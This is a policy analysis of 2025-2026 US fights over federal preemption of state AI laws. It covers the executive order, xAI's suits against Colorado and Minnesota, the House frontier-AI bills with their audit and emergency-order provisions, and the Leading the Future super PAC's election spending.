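Two of these tasks could affect transparency laws such as California's SB 53. Commerce's list must include state laws that may unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. The FCC, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, must consider a national disclosure rule for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. The order does not mention catastrophic risk, and the exemptions it lists do not include state laws meant to reduce that risk.

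Those exemptions apply only to the federal law to be proposed to Congress, which may not preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure or the state's own use of AI. The text does not stop Commerce from listing a child safety law, or the Justice Department from suing over one. However, the White House said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News.

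### Why an order cannot preempt state law

The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, but not executive orders. The order directs federal agencies in using powers they already have, so each of its measures has legal force only as far as a statute or constitutional rule supports it. The broadband provision reflects this limit, making states ineligible for money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

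The Justice Department's task force can sue a state, but the state's law stays in force until a judge blocks it or the state drops it. Attorney General Pam Bondi made herself chair of the task force, according to MLex's *Bondi stands up AI Litigation Task Force at US DOJ* (2026). The order suggests suing on the grounds that a state law conflicts with existing federal regulations, few of which deal with AI, or that it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. Courts do strike down state laws that discriminate against trade from other states or burden it excessively, but the Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in 2023. It rejected pork producers' challenge to California's rules on how farmers house pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

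Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology think tank that favors light regulation, wrote in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) that even a strong case would remove only one law. He added that the department would find it harder to sue on its own than to join a company's existing lawsuit.

The broadband condition applies to "non-deployment" funds, the money in the BEAD broadband program that states do not need for building networks. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) put these funds at $21 billion, about half the program. Congress set the terms of BEAD and did not include any about AI laws. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which runs the program, that it had no power to limit how states used the money.

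The agency's head, Arielle Roth, postponed the guidance on March 6, saying her staff needed time to review the comments. States still lacked it in June, according to a letter from Rep. McClain Delaney's office (2026). The condition depends on Commerce's list, so no state can lose money under it until that list exists. The delay also protects the administration, since a state would have trouble challenging a condition Commerce has not yet imposed.

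The FTC has the most elaborate legal theory. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the proposal, the commission would apply that ban to companies that distort a system's outputs toward undisclosed objectives instead of those that users request or reasonably expect (Arnold & Porter, 2026). If a state law required such distortion, a company could not obey it without violating the federal ban on deception, which would override the state law. The FTC's example was Colorado's AI act, which the state had repealed seven weeks earlier. PPC Land, a trade publication, read the proposal as aimed at the revised version of the act.

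This theory has a gap, because a practice deceives customers only if they don't know about it. A company that tells its users how it adjusts a model to comply with state law could probably obey both laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) told the commission that it had not shown how complying with a state law would be deceptive. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) argued that the commission cannot preempt laws that Congress has not displaced, and that it would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI outputs are accurate. In any case, a policy statement only explains how an agency interprets the law, and judges may interpret it differently.

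### xAI's suit and Colorado's retreat

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's algorithmic discrimination act on May 17, 2024, and it was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. Polis, a Democrat, and the technology industry both asked for changes as soon as he signed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). In March 2026 he published a proposal to drop the act's requirements for bias audits and detailed plans to reduce discrimination, and to rely mainly on public notices instead.

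Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court on April 9. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) counts six constitutional claims, which the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2026) groups under free speech, due process, equal protection and interstate commerce. In its speech claim, xAI argues that building an AI model is a form of expression, so a duty to prevent discriminatory outputs forces developers to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law*, 2026). The act dealt with discrimination, not with the danger Musk has often warned about, that AI could destroy humanity.

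The Justice Department moved to join xAI's suit against Colorado's AI act on April 24. It had never before intervened in a case against a state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the act violated the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause by requiring companies to prevent disparate impact, meaning worse results for one race or sex even when nobody intends them. In its view, this requirement compelled companies to discriminate. It also objected to the act's exemption for some discrimination meant to increase diversity, which it said allowed companies to discriminate.

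The department's case did not rest mainly on either of the grounds the executive order suggests, interstate commerce and existing federal regulations. The department's argument also would not work against SB 53, which does not deal with race or sex. xAI's compelled-speech claim is more of a threat to transparency laws, because those laws also require companies to publish information.

No judge has ruled on these arguments in the Colorado case. In late April all three parties asked the court to suspend its deadlines because the legislature might soon replace the act. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. His order protects companies from penalties for anything they do up to 14 days after the court decides whether to grant xAI a preliminary injunction, which would block the act while the case continues. He gave xAI 28 days to file a new motion or an amended complaint once Colorado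 had passed a replacement or issued final rules. Weiser had agreed to the pause, and the court did not find anything wrong with the act, though Jung counts the pause as the task force's first victory.

On May 14 a new statute, SB 26-189, repealed and replaced the act and moved the start date to January 1, 2027 (both dates from LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). EPIC noted that the new statute removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged, so some or all of the claims might no longer matter. According to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), the case was still open in October, Weiser's office was preparing rules under the new statute, and enforcement remained suspended.

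xAI did worse in states that fought back. It had already sued California over a law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. A judge refused to block that law, and xAI's appeal was pending in April, as Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) recount in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

On July 27 xAI sued Minnesota over a ban on "nudification" tools, which turn pictures of real people into realistic nude images. The law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's page on the case, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, records two defeats for the company. On July 31 the judge refused an emergency order because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed and filed its motion three days before the law took effect. On September 4 the judge denied a preliminary injunction, again mainly because of the delay, and found that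 xAI faced no irreparable harm. The judge did not address xAI's claim that the ban violates the First Amendment. xAI appealed the same day.

### What is known about the industry's part

It is harder to establish who in the industry asked for the order than who asked for the moratorium. OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied that summer, but they did not necessarily ask for this order. A company can want a federal statute without wanting the president to threaten states' broadband funding.

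The order gives an unusually large role to David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as the president's AI adviser. He has a part in all six tasks or in closely related ones, including advising the Justice Department on which state laws to challenge. Two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, also lobbied the Commerce Department, sending it a set of state laws they wanted on its list, according to Evans's office.

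Among developers, xAI took the most open action against a state law, as the only plaintiff in the Colorado suit. The rest of the industry had less reason to sue because Polis was already negotiating a weaker act, and his office said the March proposal had broad support from companies and consumer advocates. Anthropic, by contrast, was arguing by June 2026 that any federal preemption should be "construed narrowly", with doubtful cases going to the states.

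### Whether pressure works without a strong legal case

Even with a weak legal case, the federal government can get its way if states would rather not fight. A state that fights has to pay lawyers and might lose federal grants. Companies may also put off complying with a law they expect to disappear. A vague threat may deter more states than a precise one, because a legislature that doesn't know which laws the Commerce Department will list has reason to be careful with all of them.

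Colorado is less convincing evidence of this than it appears, because the state would probably have weakened its law without the lawsuit. The suit may still have influenced the timing or the terms. The order named Colorado's law in December, the Justice Department joined the suit in April, and the state repealed the law by the middle of May, before any court had ruled against it. But Polis had wanted to change the act since 2024, and he had supported the ten-year moratorium, which would have made it unenforceable. Weiser was also skeptical of the act, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. Polis published his plan at least three weeks before the Justice Department intervened, and one of the act's sponsors, Brianna Titone, predicted in April that lawmakers would rewrite it before June 30.

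Evidence from other states is mixed. Tech Policy Press (2026) found that 29 states had enacted AI laws by midyear and suggested that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing them, but not greatly reduced the number of laws. That is possible, but a half-year count leaves out later laws, and four legislatures, including that of Texas, hold no regular session in even-numbered years. The Associated Press reported in June that state bills had also become narrower. It attributed the change to governors having vetoed or derailed earlier, broader bills that they considered too hard on the industry.

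Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. The AP also reported that the White House had given no indication of going to court against a state AI law or withholding money from a state. The story did not account for the Colorado intervention, but its point about money is consistent with the missing broadband guidance.

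The order did not deter the states most committed to regulating frontier developers. Six months after it was issued, Illinois passed a law modeled partly on those of California and New York. Unlike those laws, it requires developers to hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own safety policies. It passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, answered the president's threat with "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." By October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted three states with laws regulating frontier developers.

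The order's main success was therefore against a state whose governor already agreed with much of it. The industry was still reporting growth in state regulation a year later. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) announced that a survey by a trade association for large technology companies had found interest in AI legislation from both parties.

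## The 2026 proposals for one federal AI law

An executive order could not override state AI laws, so the December 2025 order also told the president's advisers to propose a statute that could. The White House sent its framework to Congress on March 20, 2026. On June 4, a House Republican and a House Democrat published a much longer draft, and in July they turned part of it into a bill. All three texts would remove some or all of the states' power over how companies develop advanced AI, but they differ greatly in what the federal government would do instead. Congress had enacted none of them by early December 2026.

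### The White House framework

The framework is four pages long and covers children's safety, data centers, intellectual property, censorship, innovation and jobs. Under it, Congress would preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports the framework's position that states should not regulate AI development at all, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. States also could not penalize a developer when somebody else uses its model to break the law.

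States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. They would also keep their zoning power over data centers and their control over how state agencies use AI.

Just Security traces the phrase "undue burden" to the constitutional rule on interstate commerce, under which courts weigh a law's burden on commerce against its benefits to the state. The framework would instead have courts consider the burden on AI, and it mentions no state interest to weigh against that burden. A judge might read a comparison into the word "undue", but the framework would not ensure it.

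The exemption for general laws may also protect people less than it seems to. Chatbot companies facing lawsuits over suicides have argued that product liability law does not apply to them because a chatbot is a service, and that they owe no duty of care to users who treat it as a therapist. Unless courts reject those defenses, a state would need an AI-specific law to close the gap, and the framework could preempt that law.

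The framework's only new duties for developers concern child safety, mainly age checks and sexualized content aimed at minors. It does not require anyone to evaluate a frontier model before release. It would override California's SB 53 without creating a federal rule on catastrophic risk to replace it. In that respect it is much like the 2025 moratorium, which would have blocked state laws without setting federal rules.

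Senate Republicans were also pressing for a national framework. Marsha Blackburn, who had wanted a federal law before any moratorium, proposed her own Trump America AI Act.

### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the 2025 moratorium, wrote the House draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They released it with two more members from each party. In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors argued for more uniform rules and said AI policy would last only "if it's written by both parties".

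The draft is 269 pages long, and much of it deals with jobs, cybersecurity and research. For example, employers planning mass layoffs would have to estimate what share of the job losses AI caused. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that the rules on frontier models would not apply to most companies that only use AI.

Those rules follow SB 53 closely. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses the same thresholds (10^26 computing operations and, for the heaviest duties, $500 million in annual revenue) and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. The duties to publish safety frameworks, report on new models and disclose serious incidents are also much the same.

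The maximum penalty is $1 million, the same as California's, but it applies to each day a violation continues, so a year-long violation could cost a company $365 million. State attorneys general could receive the incident reports and sue under the federal law, but a suit by the US attorney general over the same violation would block or suspend the states' suits.

The draft is narrower than SB 53 in one respect, because it applies only to developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue. A start-up that trained a frontier model before reaching that revenue would have no obligations under the draft, but California would still require it to publish basic facts about the model.

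The draft's main addition to California's approach is an outside audit every six months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would license private auditors, and each large developer would have to hire one and give the auditor access to its records, staff and systems. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that would face these audits.

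Illinois already requires auditors to check whether a company follows its own safety policies. The federal auditors would also judge whether the policies were good enough, which would make a vague framework harder to defend.

Auditors would judge the policies by whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. If an auditor compared expected values, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster would count as a $1 billion loss, and a model expected to produce $2 billion in benefits would pass. A developer could then justify enormous risks by promising large enough benefits. The draft does not say who should estimate the benefits or whether the people exposed to the risk must share in them.

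The draft's audit section also does not penalize a company simply for ignoring an auditor's advice. The company must report its response, "if any", although CAISI could write rules that make some corrections compulsory. The developer chooses its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. CAISI could revoke the license of an auditor that lost its independence or approved models that turned out to be too dangerous. But victims of a catastrophe could sue the auditor only if its willful misconduct had killed or seriously injured someone. Without some protection from lawsuits, few firms might be willing to do the audits.

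### What the draft would take from the states

The draft would preempt state and local laws that specifically target the development of AI models. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, states would keep their general laws, common-law claims such as negligence, and laws on how people use or deploy AI. The preemption would end three years after enactment.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a document from Trahan's office on how the draft would affect particular state laws. The draft would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks for AI-generated content. It would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call noted that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing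 a law and preempting it. Companies would still have a similar federal duty if a law were federalized, so the distinction matters to them. It matters less to states, which could no longer strengthen the duty.

The ban was narrower than some critics said. The Tech Times headline said the draft would freeze state consumer protections, but most such laws concern how businesses use AI, and states would have kept those. The distinction between development and use is not always clear, however. Just Security gives the example of a state law that requires a company to check its training data for bias before releasing a model to consumers. Such a law regulates development to protect the people who will use the product, and judges could reasonably disagree about whether the ban would cover it.

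### Lobbying and objections

In May, a few days before the draft came out, a technology industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that the aides met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that wanted Congress to preempt state AI rules. The aides included senior lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI, a member of Majority Whip Tom Emmer's staff, and the legislative directors of Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who help lead the House Democrats' work on AI.

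The nonprofit, the ITI Institute, belongs to the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that praised the draft soon after its release. The council's chief executive, Jason Oxman, said he looked forward to working with Congress on "preemptive federal AI legislation".

The trip is good evidence of access but weak evidence that the industry wrote the draft. The aides returned four days before the draft's release, and the published text is date-stamped June 2, so most of its 269 pages must have existed before they left. None of the aides Shaw names worked for Obernolte or Trahan personally. The companies had more to gain from the next stage, when the subcommittee's lawyers would help decide which clauses to keep.

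But House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Their Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the challenge. Unions and consumer advocates also objected. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said it "strips states of their authority to respond to real harms".

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, had started running ads in Trahan's home state before the release, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would make federal rules the maximum for state regulation instead of the minimum. He is right about laws on model development, which states could not strengthen for three years, but not about laws on AI use.

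Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it offered too little in return for preemption. He said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft arguably does so for catastrophic risk, where its audits go beyond California's law, but it does not for training data, where it would remove California's disclosure rule without a similar replacement.

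The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), whose lawyers had criticized the 2025 moratorium, called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework for frontier AI but said Congress should not pass it. It thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

The draft also divided the industry. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) listed industry, labor and civil society groups among the draft's opponents. The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). By mid-June, some critics thought the draft too weak and others thought it too strict, and few besides its sponsors and a trade association openly defended it.

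### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and their four cosponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which develops the draft's rules on frontier models and leaves out most of the rest. It narrows the preemption and lets the federal government stop a model, a power the transparency laws do not give the states.

The *FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 U.S. House bill, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how companies manage those risks, and incident reporting. States could still protect minors from harmful AI systems, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply their general laws. California's training data rule would probably survive, because the bill preempts disclosure requirements about training only when they relate to catastrophic risk.

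A state might use the word "new" to argue that the clause does not cover SB 53, which would already be an old obligation when Congress acted. The sponsors clearly did not intend that result, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the kind of statute the clause targets. Unlike the June draft's preemption, the clause has no expiration date.

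The narrower clause therefore leaves in place most of the state laws that consumer groups were worried about and removes those that deal with the dangers AI executives have warned about. Whether that reduces safety depends on the federal rules that would replace them.

The bill sorts developers by spending as well as revenue:

| Developer | Test, over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
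| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed auditor to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

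The computing threshold applies regardless of when the developer trained the model. A company that had earned $200 million and spent $3 billion over three years would need a safety framework under this bill but not under SB 53, because its revenue would be below SB 53's $500 million threshold. But the deeper assessment would cover only the very largest companies, whereas the June draft required it of every company with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them.

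The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with new findings. By default, an order would also cover altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

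A company that supported the FRONTIER Act could thus favor preemption and still accept a serious limit on its own conduct.

Some critics of the June draft saw the new bill as an improvement. ARI published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits of AI companies, had also had concerns about the draft. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, she called the new bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" and praised its narrower preemption and its auditing rules.

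### The gap between state and federal rules

Both House texts could preempt state law before the federal replacement is ready. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause has no delayed start, so it would take effect when the president signed the bill. The sponsors' summary of the June draft mentions no delay either. Most of the federal duties would take effect later.

| Step | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
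|---|---|---|
| State laws lose force | At enactment | At enactment |
| Federal office | CAISI within 60 days, its director up to 3 months later | New under secretary of commerce |
| Rules for licensing auditors | No fixed deadline | Within 180 days |
| Companies' safety frameworks | Within 1 year | Within 1 year |
| First compliance audits | Within 1 year | Within 1 year |
| Preemption ends | After 3 years | No end date |

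A large developer could therefore ignore its published safety framework for up to a year without California being able to fine it. Some federal duties would start sooner. Both texts would require developers to publish reports with new models from the start, and the June draft gives CAISI 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports.

The June draft's timetable for audits is especially tight. If formally creating CAISI and appointing its director took all the time allowed, about seven months would remain before the first audits were due. In that time the director would have to propose rules, consider public comments, publish the final rules, review applications and license the auditors. If no auditor had a license by the deadline, developers would have nobody to hire, and Illinois could no longer enforce its own audit requirement.

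The problem is less serious because CAISI already exists, so its staff could start work before the formal deadlines. The draft also authorizes $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and lets it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. But Congress would still have to appropriate the authorized money. If it were slow to do so, state laws would remain preempted while CAISI waited for staff.

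In the June draft, the federal duties and the preemption both expire after three years, so a framework that a company published at the one-year deadline would bind it for only two years. A developer would undergo about four six-monthly audits before the requirement lapsed, unless Congress renewed it.

The objection applies less to the FRONTIER Act, because the secretary's emergency power has no waiting period. The secretary could act against a dangerous model on the first day, but with less information than intended, because the audits and assessments meant to reveal such dangers would not have begun.

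Congress could close the gap by letting each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty took effect. Companies already comply with California's rules, and the federal framework requirements are so similar that preparing for both at once would add little work, though companies might still complain about it. A developer that objected to the patchwork of state laws but accepted the substance of these duties would have little reason to oppose this change.

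### Voluntary reviews and the White House Accord

While the House texts were pending, the administration acted without Congress. At the start of June, President Trump signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. It called for government access up to 30 days before release and stated that it imposed no licensing requirement.

Within two weeks the government showed that it could restrict models anyway, when the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 against Anthropic's two most advanced models. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Anthropic withdrew both models from all users to avoid the risk of noncompliance, and cites the case as an example of the uncertainty that a clear statute could reduce. The models returned on July 1. An analysis published by Lawfare in October called the result a licensing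 system in practice.

The FRONTIER Act would limit such improvised restrictions by making the secretary's emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would gain hearings, deadlines and a route to court that the export controls did not clearly offer. This gives them a reason unrelated to state law to support the bill.

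On September 29 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

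Voluntary commitments cannot preempt state law, but they may change the debate over a federal statute, because outside audits were a large part of what the House sponsors offered in exchange for state authority. A legal audit requirement would cost less for companies that have already hired auditors. Opponents of regulation could argue that the accord makes such a requirement unnecessary. Unlike SB 53, neither the order nor the accord creates a legal penalty for a company that breaks its published safety promises.

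### Prospects in the next Congress

Lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI by September, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, expected no quick result. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported late that month that the only step Congress could plausibly take before the midterm elections was a "relatively toothless" measure on AI's electricity costs. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which had received it on July 23. If the bill isn't enacted before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will die and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

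Democrats won control of the next Congress in November, which makes another moratorium without federal rules very unlikely. But a strict law would still be hard to pass. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a strict bill would need many Republican votes. Londono sees this as an opening for a modest law.

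The parties could also agree to a trade like the FRONTIER Act, in which Democrats get binding federal duties and Republicans get preemption. Both parties could draw on company proposals, including federal blueprints from OpenAI and Anthropic and a November plan for mandatory outside testing from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. But House Democrats refused a similar trade in June, when they were in the minority, and they will have more power to set the terms in 2027.

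Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported on November 29 that the Electronic Privacy Information Center had contested every federal preemption move since December 2025. As long as Congress passes no law, state laws will set the most detailed legal duties that American frontier developers owe the public on catastrophic risk.

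## Leading the Future, the super PAC network for light regulation

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs that works to elect members of Congress who favor light regulation and a single federal AI law. Its main funders are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network started in August 2025, less than two months after the Senate struck the ten-year moratorium from the budget bill. It spent about $37 million on the 2026 congressional elections and lost the general-election race on which it spent the most.

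### What the network is and what it wants

*OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes how Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped lead a $100 million push against tougher AI laws and the lawmakers behind them. The firm had supported the moratorium. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, wrote in a post that without the right policies the country risked "ceding the future of AI", and with it economic strength and national security (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

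The lead committee, also called Leading the Future, passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A fourth super PAC, Building the Future, appeared late in the campaign to help candidates who favor data centers. The network also has a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Build American AI, which runs issue campaigns. This outline comes from the *Leading the Future* page of Citation Needed's election spending tracker, run by the writer Molly White.

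The network says it will back candidates who support a "responsible national framework" and oppose those who undermine one (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). The news site NOTUS calls such language a euphemism for blocking states from enforcing AI laws. That is partly fair, but a candidate could meet the network's standard by supporting either the FRONTIER Act or the much weaker White House framework.

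### Four donors and two sets of totals

Andreessen and Horowitz each gave the network $12.5 million on August 22, 2025, and another $12.5 million on February 11, 2026. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million on September 12, 2025. These four people gave a total of $75 million, about 99 percent of the money. The other gifts Citation Needed lists, including $500,000 from the investor Ronald Conway, come to less than $1 million.

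All six large gifts are listed under a person's name, but the tracker groups them by the donors' companies, and reporters often do the same. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), for example, said that "OpenAI money has entered the chat", although the money was the Brockmans' own. The couple later backed out of giving a second $25 million, Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reported. The distinction between personal and company money matters less for Andreessen Horowitz, because its two founders gave the money and its head of government affairs explained the gifts' purpose on the firm's behalf.

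The network has announced much higher totals than its FEC filings show. It said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in cash. Its filings for the same period showed $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million in cash, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). In April it said it had raised more than $140 million to date, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

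Some of the difference was probably money that had been pledged but not received. Andreessen and Horowitz's second $25 million arrived only in February, and the Brockmans' second $25 million never arrived. The rest may have gone to Build American AI, which doesn't make its donors public. Either way, the $125 million the network said it had raised is a poor guide to what its super PACs could spend.

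Even the tracker's $80.8 million total for the super PACs is a little high. The individual gifts add up to about $75.9 million, and the tracker seems to double-count $5 million that the lead committee transferred to Think Big.

Of that money, the network spent $37.3 million on independent expenditures in 50 races. It finished the campaign with just over $20 million, according to a WIRED figure cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That leaves roughly $18 million for everything else, such as staff, consultants and donations to other political groups. One donation went to a PAC supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, where state AI regulation was in dispute (WYSU, 2026).

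### Investors who reject the warnings

Andreessen does not believe that AI threatens humanity. In a 2023 essay, he called the idea that AI would decide to kill people a category error because, in his view, software has no wants of its own. Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* quotes the Washington Post describing the network's goal as "to quash a philosophical debate" over the risk of AI overpowering humanity. In its own statements, the network talks about innovation, jobs and China.

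Andreessen's spending is therefore consistent with his stated views. Someone who thinks a danger is imaginary has no reason to accept rules against it, and can pay to remove them without hypocrisy. But this consistency doesn't prove he is sincere. His firm invests in AI companies, including OpenAI, according to Americans for Financial Reform, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules. Light regulation would probably make those investments more valuable whether or not the warnings were true.

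Andreessen's sincerity hardly matters for judging other people's warnings, though. He and Horowitz are a useful baseline because they have a great deal of money in AI, and Andreessen at least has said he is not afraid of it. A company whose chief executive says AI could kill very many people ought to behave differently from them. If it supports the same groups for the same purposes, the warning has had no visible effect on its politics. If it behaves differently, it may fear a catastrophe, or it may favor a rule that would hurt its competitors more than itself.

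Leading the Future, which Andreessen funds, supports the final version of New York's RAISE Act. A frontier developer that accepts such a law and nothing stronger supports no more regulation than the network does, so its position is weak evidence that the developer's leaders mean what they say about AI causing human extinction.

The Brockmans fit this baseline less well, since Greg Brockman is president of a company whose chief executive signed the 2023 extinction statement.

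### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC network, and the two share a strategist and donors. Americans for Financial Reform calculated that Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had given $74 million to the major crypto and AI PACs by late July 2026, which means about $24 million went to groups other than Leading the Future.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the model, in which an industry raises a very large fund, uses it to punish a few candidates who want to regulate the industry, and gives money to allies or potential allies in both parties. The size of the fund matters even if most of it goes unspent, because any lawmaker could be the next target.

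Crypto groups spent $133 million on the 2024 elections, including $40 million on the Ohio Senate race, where the Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his seat. Fairshake took credit, saying that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Brown might have lost anyway, but senators deciding how to vote on a crypto bill couldn't be sure of that, which helped the industry.

Leading the Future has followed the model closely in rewarding allies. In the first primaries of March 2026, it spent at least $500,000 supporting each of three Republicans, two in Texas and one in North Carolina, and all three won. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that Think Big spent more than $700,000 supporting Dan Koh in a Massachusetts Democratic primary in which he led by 15 to 20 points. Spending on a candidate that far ahead is unlikely to change who wins, but the candidate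 will remember who spent it, and the network can count another victory.

The network spent $8.2 million opposing candidates, all of it against Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act and lost a congressional primary in June. In an NPR interview carried in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White said that one junior congressman would have had little effect on federal AI law. She thought the spending was mainly a message to other candidates.

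The network spent nothing opposing Republicans, which is a little surprising because Republican opposition had defeated the moratorium. It spent $18.8 million, half of its total, supporting Republicans and $10.3 million supporting Democrats. Attacking a Republican could have damaged its goodwill with the party that then controlled both chambers of Congress and the White House.

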